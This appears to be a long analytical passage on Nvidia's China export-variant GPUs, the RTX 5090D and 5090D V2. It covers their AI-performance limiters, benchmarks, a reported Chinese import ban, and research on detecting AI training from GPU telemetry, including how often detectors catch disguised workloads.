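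Partial recovery of the lost speed would also matter more for an export variant than it did for a mining card. An LHR card running at 70 per cent of full speed was more profitable than one at 50 per cent, but still a worse purchase than a card without the limiter. The RTX 5090D's rated TPP would cross the notification threshold with a gain of little more than one per cent. An unlock that recovered a fifth of the lost speed would attract little attention from gamers, but it would put the card over the threshold on which its export depended.

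It is hard to tell whether the limiter achieved Nvidia's commercial aim. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) puts Nvidia's sales of mining cards at $155 million, $266 million, $105 million and $24 million in the four quarters of the financial year ending January 2022. Sales fell sharply in the quarter that began just before NBMiner's update. Miners who could get 70 per cent of full mining speed from a gaming card had less reason to buy a mining card, but mining was also becoming less attractive for other reasons, and no source gives the number of GeForce cards that went to miners.

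### What changes when the workload is AI

Recognising AI workloads is harder than recognising Ethereum mining, as Nvidia's driver had to do in 2021. Ethereum's miners all ran one calculation, and the network rejected the results of any other. No outside party checks a neural network's arithmetic in that way, so a developer can store the numbers at a different precision or reorganise the calculation and often get answers that are about as good. Training models, writing text and generating images also use a chip in different ways.

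Games also make AI workloads harder to limit than mining. Hardly any game reads memory the way Ethereum mining did, so Nvidia could slow that pattern with little effect on gamers. But games with DLSS use the same tensor cores as AI programs, and Nvidia sells its cards partly on that feature. A limiter that slowed every program using the tensor cores heavily could slow those games too.

Nvidia has much more reason to make an export limiter work than it had with the mining limiter. It was paid for an LHR card whether or not a miner later unlocked it, and miners had long been good customers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has penalised Nvidia for obscuring how much of its revenue came from them. If an export limiter failed publicly, the US government could restrict the product, which would be as costly as the H20 restriction was. Losses like that would justify the expense of placing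 the limit deeper than the driver and checking every driver before release for a mistake like 470.05.

That incentive is strongest before the sale, when the chip has to meet the rule. Afterwards Nvidia has been paid, and an easily removed limit makes its next card more attractive to buyers in China. It then has reason to fix a broken limit mainly if it expects the US government to find out. With mining, the government would have found out quickly, because owners posted their hash rates within days and NiceHash advertised its unlock to win customers. A company in China that unlocked several thousand cards for AI would have good reason to keep it secret.

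## The RTX 5090D: a full chip with its AI performance held down

The GeForce RTX 5090D is the export variant whose limit most resembles the mining limiter. Nvidia released it in China on 30 January 2025 for 16,499 yuan, about $2,250, and published almost nothing about how it had slowed the card down. Most of what people believe about its limiter comes from one forum post written before the release.

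### What Nvidia published

On paper, the RTX 5090D differs from the RTX 5090 only in its rating of 2,375 AI TOPS instead of 3,352, which puts its TPP just below 4,800. According to Tom's Hardware, it keeps all 21,760 general-purpose cores and all 32 gigabytes of memory. Card makers' specifications do not explain the lower rating either. Gigabyte's *GeForce RTX™ 5090 D GAMING 32G* lists the same clock speed and memory as the RTX 5090 and advertises "Max AI performance with FP4 and DLSS 4".

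The claim that firmware imposes the limit also began as a rumour. In November 2024, two months before the announcement, AleksandarK's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D "China Edition"*, on the hardware site TechPowerUp, reported that the card would be a regular RTX 5090 with modified firmware. By the following spring the site was describing the firmware limit as fact, though Nvidia had not confirmed it.

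The published figures give the rumour some support. To reach 2,375 by disabling tensor cores, Nvidia would have had to leave about 482 of the 680 working. That averages 2.8 per processor block instead of four, so some blocks would have fewer than others, which would be an odd way to cut down a chip. The resulting TPP is also a round number, 4,750, which looks more like a chosen target enforced in code than the result of disabling hardware. The RTX 4090D, which Nvidia did cut in hardware, has a TPP of 4,707, which is what its remaining units produce at its official clock speed. This evidence is circumstantial, but nothing published counts against the rumour.

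The limiter has to work at every bit length, whatever its mechanism, because the rule counts a chip's highest score. It must therefore hold the tensor cores to about 297 trillion operations a second in 16-bit numbers, 594 trillion in 8-bit and 1,188 trillion in 4-bit. Tom's Hardware thought Nvidia was unlikely to have met the rule by switching off one of these formats, because the RTX 50 cards use AI to generate extra frames in games, a feature Nvidia was advertising heavily.

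### One post on Chiphell

HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* traced the story of the limiter to Omonob, a user of Chiphell, a Chinese forum for hardware enthusiasts. Omonob's post included a screenshot of Windows listing an RTX 5090D among a computer's devices. The screenshot is evidence that Nvidia's driver recognised the model, but not that the card had any of the locks Omonob described.

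Omonob wrote that the card slows down after three seconds when it detects AI or mining work, that its owner cannot raise the power limit, and that several cards cannot work together. English-language sites relied on machine translations of this and interpreted it differently. Tom's Hardware took the AI lock to apply to inference, which means running already trained models, but added that generative AI was apparently unaffected. These claims seem to conflict, since generating text or images is inference. HotHardware understood the lock as a cap on power consumption and inferred that it would probably lower the card's clock speeds.

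The translation in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GeForce RTX 5090D for China has restricted AI, crypto-mining performance* may explain the contradiction. There, the card "locks the computing power in 3 seconds for alchemy". Alchemy is Chinese developers' slang for training neural networks, so Omonob was probably writing about training. If so, an exemption for generative AI makes sense, because image generators could run at full speed while training could not.

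According to another line in the translation, the owner is not allowed to pull the card's power consumption "online". Tom's Hardware took this to mean that nobody could adjust the card over the internet. But the Chinese words for "online" and "upper limit" sound identical, and people often type one for the other, so Omonob may only have been repeating the complaint that the power limit was fixed.

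Omonob also admitted not knowing whether the ordinary RTX 5090 behaved the same way. This matters most for the claim about several cards, because Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that Nvidia's driver restricts direct transfers between ordinary RTX 5090s too. Someone who found two RTX 5090Ds slow together could have run into that restriction and mistaken it for a lock on the Chinese model. Tom's Hardware reported Omonob's claim that the lock was in the "bottom layer of the Linux system". That could mean the kernel driver, where owners can edit the code, or the firmware beneath it, where they can't.

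The mining lock and the three-second delay also make the post less convincing. Ethereum had stopped needing miners more than two years earlier, and Nvidia had then dropped its own mining limiter. If the delay exists, every AI program runs at the full 3,352 AI TOPS before the limiter acts, and Nvidia could hardly defend 2,375 as the card's maximum.

### What testers have measured

Omonob was wrong about the power limit on at least some cards. Around the launch, ASUS's Chinese branch cooled an RTX 5090D with liquid nitrogen and ran it at 3,390 megahertz, according to TechPowerUp. It finished about 16 per cent ahead of a card at standard settings. RTX 5090Ds later held the top places in several graphics benchmarks on HWBot, a site that keeps overclocking records, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-exclusive RTX 5090D dominates in 3DMark benchmark records*. The record-holders used a Galax edition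 with two power connectors.

In 2025 somebody also leaked firmware that raises an RTX 5090D's power limit from the standard 575 watts to 2,001. Tom's Hardware's *Unverified BIOS allegedly pushes RTX 5090D to over 2000 Watts* described it as a file for an ASUS card, while PC Games Hardware's *2.001-Watt-BIOS geleakt* (2025) attributed it to Galax. PC Games Hardware added that owners of an ordinary RTX 5090 could not install it. It gave no reason, but the most likely one is that each card stores its model and rejects firmware meant for another. If that check also works in the other direction, installing the official RTX 5090 firmware cannot turn an RTX 5090D into an RTX 5090.

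The overclockers ran graphics tests, so their records are not evidence about the AI limit. A limiter that acts only on AI work would not have affected those tests.

The same problem affects the broadest comparison of the two cards, a page on PassMark's benchmark site called *GeForce RTX 5090 D vs GeForce RTX 5090*, which averages results from many computers. In October 2026 the RTX 5090D scored 42,260 in graphics against 38,988 for the RTX 5090, and 26,534 against 24,412 in general computing. The chips are the same, so the RTX 5090Ds were probably in better computers. Still, the computing score suggests that the limiter doesn't slow ordinary calculation on the general-purpose cores. Early results from Blender, a 3D rendering program, also showed no obvious handicap. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090 beats RTX 4090 by 36% in the Blender benchmark* reported that the RTX 5090D was 40 per cent faster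 than the RTX 4090D, and the RTX 5090 was 36 per cent faster than the RTX 4090. But there was only one result for each of the new cards, and the testers used different versions of the program.

### The missing AI test

No published test is known to compare the RTX 5090 and RTX 5090D on the same AI program, or to run two RTX 5090Ds on one task. The 29 per cent cut is Nvidia's own rating and has not been publicly measured. This is surprising, because the card was on sale for months to hobbyists who test hardware.

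The RTX 5090D may perform almost the same as the RTX 5090 on work limited by memory bandwidth, such as generating text with a language model for one user, because the two cards' memory is equally fast.

Training depends more on the tensor cores, but even there the limit may not matter much. Developers who train in 16-bit numbers commonly add up the products in 32-bit numbers, and Nvidia halves the speed of this mode on every RTX 5090. Luo and colleagues put the halved rate at 209.5 trillion operations a second, below the RTX 5090D's 16-bit ceiling of about 297 trillion. Nvidia's rating is consistent with two designs for the limiter. If the limiter only stops the tensor cores from exceeding a fixed rate, a program that trains in this mode would stay below the limit, and the RTX 5090D would train as fast as the card that Nvidia sells elsewhere. If the limiter instead slows all tensor-core work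 by 29 per cent, the same program would drop to about 148 trillion operations a second.

A lock that stopped several cards from working together would have mattered far more than a 29 per cent cut in AI performance. Luo and colleagues trained their language model on ordinary RTX 5090s for less than $5,090. At their estimated price of $0.31 an hour, that buys about 16,400 card-hours, or roughly a week on 96 cards and nearly two years on one. Their cards reached about 73 per cent of peak speed, so the links between them, though much slower than a data-centre chip's, were good enough for a small model. A laboratory whose RTX 5090Ds really could not work together would have had to give up the project.

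No one has publicly shown that they removed the RTX 5090D's limit. The closest case was in October 2026, when modders lifted a different restriction on older Nvidia cards. That restriction halves the speed of 16-bit calculations whose totals are kept in 32 bits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*, lifting it raised the RTX 4090's peak rate for these calculations from 165.6 to 331.6 trillion operations a second. Real programs gained less. One owner's matrix multiplications typically ran 12 to 34 per cent faster in one 16-bit format and up to 20 per cent faster in another, while chatbots wrote at about the same speed as before. The modders also made an experimental version for the RTX 4090D, which was tested on a single card. The modification does not cover the RTX 50 series, which includes the RTX 5090D, and one of the developers said that series was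 out of scope.

The October unlock did not change the RTX 4090D's TPP, because Nvidia's rating already assumes the faster mode. Owners therefore get more AI speed from an export variant whose legal status is unchanged. The unlock also shows that a limit can hold for years and then fail quickly. Nvidia had applied this restriction since the RTX 20 series of 2018, and the modders removed it from three generations of cards within a short time. The RTX 5090D has been out for less than two years, so its record so far is weak evidence that its limit will last.

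As with the data-centre chips, the lack of an unlock is weak evidence that the limiter is strong. Owners who mainly generate text would gain little from an unlock. Ordinary RTX 5090s also reach Chinese laboratories, as the Tsinghua cluster shows, and laboratories that can get them don't need to unlock the RTX 5090D.

### The halt in April 2025

The RTX 5090D lost its market before anyone had publicly tested its limiter. In April 2025, after the US government began to require licences for chips with the H20's bandwidth, a Chinese post claimed that Nvidia would supply no RTX 5090D chips in the second quarter and had temporarily cancelled all undelivered orders. The writer called this "equivalent to the RTX5090D being officially banned from sale", according to the machine translation in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #RTX 5090*. The post is no better sourced than Omonob's, but Nvidia replaced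 the card within months, which fits the claim.

It is less clear why the new requirement affected the card, since its memory and its links to other chips are far slower than the H20's. Either the government gave Nvidia lower thresholds than the public description suggests, or Nvidia stopped selling the card as a precaution. In the replacement, Nvidia cut the memory bandwidth from 1,792 gigabytes a second to 1,344. Nvidia is unlikely to have made its flagship gaming card worse without a reason, so the government's limit probably lies between those two numbers.

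Cards already in China stayed there. Dealers were still selling the first RTX 5090D that August, well above its official price.

### The RTX 5090D V2

The replacement, the RTX 5090D V2, went on sale in August 2025. MSI's *GeForce RTX 5090 D v2 24G VENTUS 3X OC* (2025) gives it 24 gigabytes of memory over a connection 384 bits wide, with each bit line carrying 28 gigabits a second. The bandwidth follows from those two numbers:

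V2: 384 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,344 gigabytes a second

First RTX 5090D: 512 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792 gigabytes a second

The V2's memory bandwidth is exactly a quarter lower than the first RTX 5090D's. Nvidia could have made the same cut, to 1,344 gigabytes a second, by keeping the 512-bit connection and using firmware to slow each line to 21 gigabits a second, but that limit would have been easier to undo. Owners routinely speed up their cards' memory, and ASUS's team had pushed the first RTX 5090D's to 34 gigabits a second. On a 512-bit card, that speed would have more than reversed the cut. On the V2, it gives 1,632 gigabytes a second, still less than the first card had as standard. Nvidia may simply have wanted to save the cost of eight gigabytes of memory.

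The loss of eight gigabytes seems to be a side effect of the narrower memory connection, which has room for fewer memory chips. Neither TPP nor the April 2025 requirement, as Nvidia described it, depends on how much memory a card has.

The Chinese review site Expreview tested the V2 against the first RTX 5090D. Khan reports the results in *China-Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks Reveal 2% Slower Gaming Performance*.

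| Test | How much slower the V2 was |
|---|---|
| Games and 3DMark graphics tests | 1 to 2 per cent at most |
| Blender, "Monster" scene | 10.5 per cent |
| Blender, "Classroom" scene | 15.9 per cent |
| Blender, "Junkshop" scene | up to 19 per cent |
| V-Ray rendering, general-purpose cores | about 7.5 per cent |
| V-Ray rendering, with ray-tracing hardware | about 20 per cent |
| UL Procyon, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 language models | up to 10 per cent |

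The lower bandwidth explains the losses better than the smaller memory, which Khan blames, because a program that runs out of memory usually fails or becomes very slow, and the losses here are moderate. If bandwidth alone set the speed, cutting it by a quarter would have slowed the language models by a quarter, but they slowed by less. Something else therefore held back both cards for part of the time. It could have been the AI limiter, but it could equally have been the software or the rest of the computer, and only a comparison with an ordinary RTX 5090 would show whether the limiter was responsible.

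By these figures, the V2's new limit hurt 3D rendering more than it hurt language models. An export control on AI chips should do the opposite. The result was also awkward for Nvidia, which was marketing the card to gamers and 3D animators.

The V2's official price was 16,499 yuan, the same as the first card's at launch, but by then the first card was selling for about $500 more.

MSI's specifications also raise the question of whether the limiter holds the tensor cores to a fixed rate or lets them speed up with the clock. The company sells its V2 with a boost clock of 2,437 megahertz, slightly faster than the 2,407 of the first RTX 5090D. If the V2 has the same AI rating as the first 5090D at the same official clock, and its tensor cores speed up with the clock, MSI's card would have a TPP of about 4,809 out of the box, above the 4,800 threshold. If the rate is fixed, the faster clock makes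 no difference to the TPP. An official would have to ask Nvidia or measure a card to find out.

### AI clusters and rebuilt cards

*China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*, from The Next Web, reports that Chinese AI developers who could not get Nvidia's data-centre chips still bought the V2 in large numbers and installed it in racks to train and run models. If that is right, it counts against Omonob's claim that the cards cannot work together, at least for this later version. The evidence is not decisive, because a company that only serves users can put a complete model on each card, so the cards never need to exchange data. Training a model across several cards does require that exchange, but The Next Web named no company, cluster or result.

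Other buyers have changed the hardware of Nvidia's gaming cards. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent Chinese repair shops that salvage parts from dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. These shops commonly replace a card's memory chips with larger ones so it can handle bigger models. Converted cards also appear in a Chinese-language thread, *Vllm启动时,日志卡在nccl相关部分,不继续往下*, on the forum of vLLM, a program for serving language models. A user asked why a server with at least seven RTX 4090s stalled during startup, at the stage where the cards begin to communicate. The log lists 49,140 megabytes of memory on each card, about 48 gigabytes, which is twice the 24 gigabytes Nvidia built into the RTX 4090.

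Rebuilding older cards with more memory is well established. The owners in Tom's Hardware's report on the October 2026 unlock had RTX 3080s rebuilt with 20 gigabytes and RTX 2080 Tis rebuilt with 22. If workshops did the same to a V2, they could more than replace the memory that Nvidia removed, but they would not restore its bandwidth, because larger memory chips still use the same 384-bit connection. A V2 with 48 gigabytes could hold a model twice as big, but it could read the whole model at most 28 times a second instead of 56.

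To undo the bandwidth cut as well, a workshop would have to widen the memory connection back to 512 bits. Whether that is possible depends on whether Nvidia disabled the chip's other memory connections with fuses or only left them unused, which Nvidia has not disclosed. Even if it is possible, the workshop would have to repeat the work on every card.

The rebuilt cards are a problem for the export rules mainly because memory size isn't one of the rules' criteria. A workshop that doubles a card's memory changes what an AI developer can do with it, but not its TPP or bandwidth.

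### The reported Chinese ban

Chinese customs put the V2 on a list of banned goods in May 2026, according to a Financial Times report that cited a document and two people with knowledge of the matter. Tom's Hardware described the report in *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The Next Web reported that import permits ended on 15 May, the week Huang was in Beijing with President Trump. When The Next Web published its report, Chinese customs had issued no notice, and nobody had disclosed the legal basis for the ban.

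The ban's most likely motive is industrial policy. The Next Web reported that Beijing had been telling its largest AI companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, including the H20, saying that Huawei and Cambricon, both Chinese chipmakers, now offered equivalents. A gaming card that developers were using in place of data-centre chips would have undermined that instruction. Asia Times expected the ban to hurt gamers and hobbyist AI developers, who have fewer alternatives than the big companies.

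Colorful, a Chinese company that makes Nvidia graphics cards, said in June that no ban had been decided and that it was still making and selling the V2 (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). It was exhibiting a new version of the card for overclockers at the Computex trade show at the time. The denial is some evidence against a ban, since a card maker would notice if its supply of chips stopped. But Colorful had cards to sell, and it could have kept building them for a while from chips already in the country. Officials can also withhold import permits without announcing a decision, so Colorful and the Financial Times could both have been right.

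Some restriction on imports probably did exist in May, since a document and two sources are better evidence than one company's remark at a trade show. How long it lasted is less clear. Global Trade Alert's database entry *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips* (2026) lists the restriction as in force with no end date, but it relies on the same press reports, and its last recorded update is from 22 May, two weeks before Colorful's denial.

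## Can a driver tell AI work from other work?

According to the forum post about the RTX 5090D, the card slows down three seconds after it detects AI work. Unlike the 2021 mining limiter, such a limiter has to classify programs that did not exist when Nvidia shipped it.

The chipmaker must also decide which AI work to slow. Most research covers only how to detect whether a GPU is training a model, because proposals to regulate AI usually concentrate on large training runs. A limiter that slowed only training would leave the card fast at running finished models, which is what Chinese companies reportedly wanted the H20 for. A limiter that slowed every neural network would also slow the AI features that Nvidia advertises to gamers.

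### What the software can observe

The driver has some evidence before a program does any work, because the program's GPU code passes through it and shows which libraries the program calls and which instructions it contains. Once the program is running, the driver can read sensors and counters on the card. Nvidia's management library reports how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and PCI Express traffic in each direction.

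Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read these nine values once a second without measurably slowing the program. Nvidia's chips also have hundreds of more detailed counters, but reading them continuously can be impractical. One method the paper cites makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long. A gaming card's limiter has to rely on signals that take almost no computing time to collect, or it would slow the games it is not meant to restrict.

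| Signal | Training | Running a trained model | Games | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries called | CUDA and neural-network libraries | The same | Graphics interfaces, plus DLSS | CUDA and mathematical libraries |
| Instructions | Mostly 16-bit tensor operations, sometimes 8-bit | Tensor operations in 16, 8 or 4 bits | Mostly 32-bit, with some tensor operations | Mostly 32-bit and 64-bit |
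| Tensor cores and memory | Heavy use of both, in a repeating cycle | Tensor cores busy while reading a prompt, memory busy while writing the answer | Short bursts of tensor work in each frame | Varies widely |
| Power draw | High, with regular dips | High while reading, lower while writing | Follows the scene and the frame rate | Varies widely |
| Traffic between cards | Heavy and regular if several cards share the work | Little if the model fits on one card | Almost none | Heavy if several cards share a simulation |
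| Duration | Hours to weeks | As long as users send requests | Up to a few hours | Minutes to days |

Training repeats a cycle of three stages. In the forward pass the network processes some examples, in the backward pass the program calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and in the update it changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this makes training hard to hide, since it takes three times as much energy as running the model on the same number of tokens. But a driver can measure energy without knowing the number of tokens. A card that processes three times as many prompt tokens uses about as much energy as one that is training, so total energy alone doesn't distinguish them.

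Software has to combine signals to identify how a model is running. *Penrose* (2025), a study of how to profile GPUs in everyday use, describes a run in which the chip spent 15.2 per cent of its active time reading prompts, which uses the tensor cores heavily while memory traffic is light. When the researchers kept the totals for each counter but paired the readings at random, this combination appeared only 1.9 per cent of the time. A limiter that checked each counter separately would have missed most of the pattern.

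In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) considered the size of the numbers a chip processes too unreliable for telling training from running a model. Developers often train in 16 bits and compress the finished model to eight or four, but some train large models in eight bits, as DeepSeek did with V3. Scher and Thiergart rated it more feasible to watch for changes to the weights in memory, since training must change them and running a model normally doesn't, but estimated that this could take up to three years to develop.

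Cloud companies have better evidence than a driver. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expected a leading training run of that year to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication among them and little internet traffic. Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing and maintenance. A driver manages the cards in one computer and has no information about the other servers in the cluster.

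### Why games resemble AI work

AI work and other work overlap most on gaming cards, where a limiter would have to tell them apart. According to Nvidia's description of the RTX 5090's chip design, the newest version of DLSS uses transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Neural shaders put small neural networks into the programs that draw surfaces, and a processor on the chip schedules AI models for speech, translation and characters' behaviour alongside the graphics. A game with a talking character may therefore be running a language model.

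Games still use the tensor cores in a recognisable way, running small networks once per frame and spending the rest of the time on drawing. But generating images while editing a photograph also uses the cores in short bursts, and games that rely more on neural rendering use them for longer. The difference between gaming and AI work shrinks with each generation of games.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a simple rule could separate training from other AI work by its arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. On an H100, 101 of the 286 non-training set-ups they tried fell in the range typical of training. Programs that recognise images entered that range when they processed more images at once, and reading prompts in 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly. Only writing answers was clearly distinct from training, because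 it spends most of its time waiting for memory. A usable detector therefore has to follow a program's behaviour over time.

Heim and colleagues thought that observable properties would probably be enough to distinguish AI work from graphics and scientific work on AI chips. A year later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed finding robust indicators for this as future work.

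### How well detectors do when users cooperate

Researchers were identifying programs from their electricity use before anyone proposed doing so to regulate AI. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) measured the power draw of a rack of scientific computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, aiming to stop people misusing shared machines. When their method identified a program, it was right up to 97 per cent of the time, and it found 95 per cent of the runs.

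Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published data from 3,430 jobs on a computing cluster and invited others to beat their results. Each sample held about a minute of readings from seven GPU sensors, and the task was to identify which of 26 neural networks the job was training. Their best method was right 93 per cent of the time on samples from the middle of a job but only 83 per cent on samples from the beginning. They suggested that many programs start by loading and preparing data in the same way. This is a problem for a limiter that has to act within seconds, because it has data only from the least distinctive part of the run. The challenge did not test whether AI can be told apart from other work, since every labelled job was AI training.

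Heim and colleagues doubted that such results would carry over to ordinary cloud customers, because the researchers had mostly run the labelled programs themselves, on a few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues wrote that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if a cloud company had to report customers to a regulator. They recommended asking customers to declare their work and investigating the doubtful cases. A limiter in a driver has to act on its initial classification, without such an investigation.

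Rahman and Tajdari's study comes closest to a driver's situation, because it uses only the card's readings. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200 and including the RTX 5090. 867 runs trained a model, 352 ran one and 185 did something else. Their detector combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the readings. It classified 98.2 per cent of 30-second samples correctly, and did almost as well with five-second samples. It missed about 1 per cent of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the others.

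When the researchers left one GPU model out of the data and tested the detector on that model's undisguised runs, accuracy never fell below 99.8 per cent. But their non-AI work consisted of simulations, cryptocurrency mining, 3D rendering, video processing and idle cards. They list no games, so the study doesn't test whether the detector can tell AI work from gaming, which is the distinction that matters most for a gaming card.

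Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured an H200 GPU from outside by clamping a sensor around its power cables and taking ten million readings a second. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other programs, their detector distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because the chip is mostly waiting for memory during it and its power draw drops briefly.

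### Programs the detector has not met

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from the same type of GPU. One had been trained on ordinary programs, and the other on both ordinary programs and disguised AI training. The second detector caught all three runs in which AI training shared the GPU with a model answering users, but it also flagged every sample of prompt reading, which every chatbot does, as AI training. The first flagged only 2.4 per cent of the prompt reading but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. A user could not have predicted from how the detectors were trained which mistake each would make.

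A limiter in a gaming card's driver would face this problem from the day the card goes on sale. The chipmaker could include a retrained detector in each new driver, but the buyers the limit targets could keep the old driver, whose detector would be the least able to recognize current AI methods.

Kimpson's own method records the permitted work and flags anything else, so it doesn't need to learn what training looks like. With complete recordings of a model reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of samples of hidden training. Kimpson also inserted 188 short bursts of training between ordinary requests, and the method caught all of them, typically within three seconds. But when the recordings left out prompt reading, it flagged all prompt reading too.

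This suggests a limiter that would instead recognise games and slow everything else. It could work in a data centre whose owner has agreed to a short list of tasks, but owners of gaming cards have made no such agreement. Nvidia would have to record every game, video editor and 3D program, and each new release would run slowly until Nvidia had recorded it. Even ordinary variation causes errors. A detector based on recordings that Kimpson made in a few minutes on one day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

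### How well detectors do when users adapt

Nearly all the accuracy figures above are for users who did not try to hide their workloads. Rahman and Tajdari also tested their detector against users who did, in five rounds. In each round they disguised training in new ways, measured how often the existing detector caught it, and then retrained the detector. In the last round they designed the disguises with full knowledge of how the detector worked. The table shows the share of disguised training that the detector recognised.

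| Round | Existing detector | Retrained, but without examples of the disguise under test | Retrained with examples of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 96% | 59 to 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20 to 95% | 80 to 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 48 to 57% | 87 to 100% | 100% |
| 4, one card | 83 to 100% | 98 to 100% | 100% |
| 4, several cards | 71 to 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, detector's workings known | 6 to 100% | 43 to 87% | 100% |

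Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage, because retraining always restored detection and the retrained detectors handled new disguises better. That is fair for a regulator who can update the detector at will. But if the owner refuses driver updates, the relevant results are those in the first column, which go as low as 6 per cent. The owner can also study the copy of the limiter on disk at leisure, which is close to the conditions of the fifth round.

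Gargiulo and Kulp found a similar pattern from outside the chip. They disguised training in four ways and tested a detector on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training hidden by each of three disguises. For the fourth, it caught between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, until the researchers added a rule to spot the weight update.

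However, disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments. The RTX 5090D's AI rating is 29 per cent lower than the RTX 5090's, so an owner who hid training from a limiter of that strength would generally lose at least as much speed as the limiter would take. Someone who knew the detector well might find a disguise that slowed training less, but imperfect detection can be good enough when the penalty for detection is mild. Owners removing such a limiter are a greater threat to it than owners disguising their work.

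*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about whole buildings, using simulated data. When many GPUs train one model, they all compute and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in step. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs while raising false alarms on 1 per cent of other samples. The only disguise that defeated it required 93 to 267 per cent more computing in small-scale tests. But because the method detects this rhythm, other machines with a similar cycle also set it off. A single gaming card training a small model has no other cards to wait for, so the rhythm would be a much weaker clue.

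These studies also assume that the measurements are genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp note that software under the operator's control could report false counter values or replay those from an innocent program. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) raises the same concern about utilisation counters, clocks and memory traffic. Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on hardware that protects the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by using a sensor that belongs to the inspector, but a chipmaker can't attach one to every graphics card it sells. A limiter in the driver depends on readings that pass through software the owner can change, so its accuracy against a determined owner could be far below any figure in these studies.

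### False alarms

A detector that is right most of the time can still be wrong in most of its alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 session in 50 on a gaming card is AI training, and that a limiter catches 95 per cent of those sessions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. Of 1,000 sessions, 20 are training, and the limiter catches 19. The other 980 are games, video editing and so on, and the limiter slows about 20 of them. So about half of its alarms are false:

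Share of alarms that are correct = (0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.02) = 49 per cent

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following cases show.

| Case, for 1,000 sessions | Training sessions caught | Other sessions slowed | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 19 of 20 | 20 | 51% |
| Training is 1 session in 500 | 2 of 2 | 20 | 91% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's error rates | 20 of 20 | 30 | 60% |
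| Users adapt and the limiter catches only 43% | 9 of 20 | 20 | 70% |
| The limiter wrongly flags only 0.1% | 19 of 20 | 1 | 5% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97 per cent of their detector's alarms were correct. This is higher than the 60 per cent in the table because the mix of work was different. Their error rates imply that a little over half of their samples were training, far more than on a typical gamer's computer. Nearly all the alarms would also be correct in a rack of gaming cards at an AI company, where most sessions might be training. The same driver has to serve AI companies and gamers, so the false alarms fall mainly on gamers, who have done nothing the export rules are meant to prevent.

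False alarms are a worse problem for a limiter that checks repeatedly. A detector that checked every five seconds and was wrong 2 per cent of the time would raise about 14 false alarms an hour. A designer can reduce this by waiting for several suspicious periods. Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five overlapping samples looked wrong. Even so, an ordinary detector that had learned to recognise training raised three false alarms in less than half an hour of a model writing answers, though the test was too short to give a reliable rate. Waiting longer before raising an alarm would help, but any AI program would run at full speed in the meantime.

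The designer can also require stronger evidence before the limiter acts, but it will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to choose a sensitive setting and a company with customers to choose a cautious one. The chipmaker makes this choice for an export variant. Its customers notice false alarms immediately, while nobody may ever notice a missed AI program. The chipmaker will therefore probably choose a setting that favours gamers unless the government specifies how much AI work the limiter must catch.

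### A cap that needs no detection

A chipmaker can slow one type of instruction in every program, without identifying which programs are AI. Nvidia already does this on its gaming cards to 64-bit arithmetic and to tensor operations that add up 16-bit products in 32-bit numbers. Because such a cap doesn't classify programs, it can't mistake other work for AI, it also applies to programs written later, and owners can't avoid it by making training look like a game.

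Moving tensor operations to the RTX 5090D's general-purpose cores to avoid the cap would make them slower. The card's 21,760 general-purpose cores can each multiply and add once per clock cycle, which comes to about 105 trillion operations a second at the official clock speed. Nvidia's rating for the card implies that the tensor cores, even with the cap, perform about 297 trillion 16-bit operations a second, almost three times as many.

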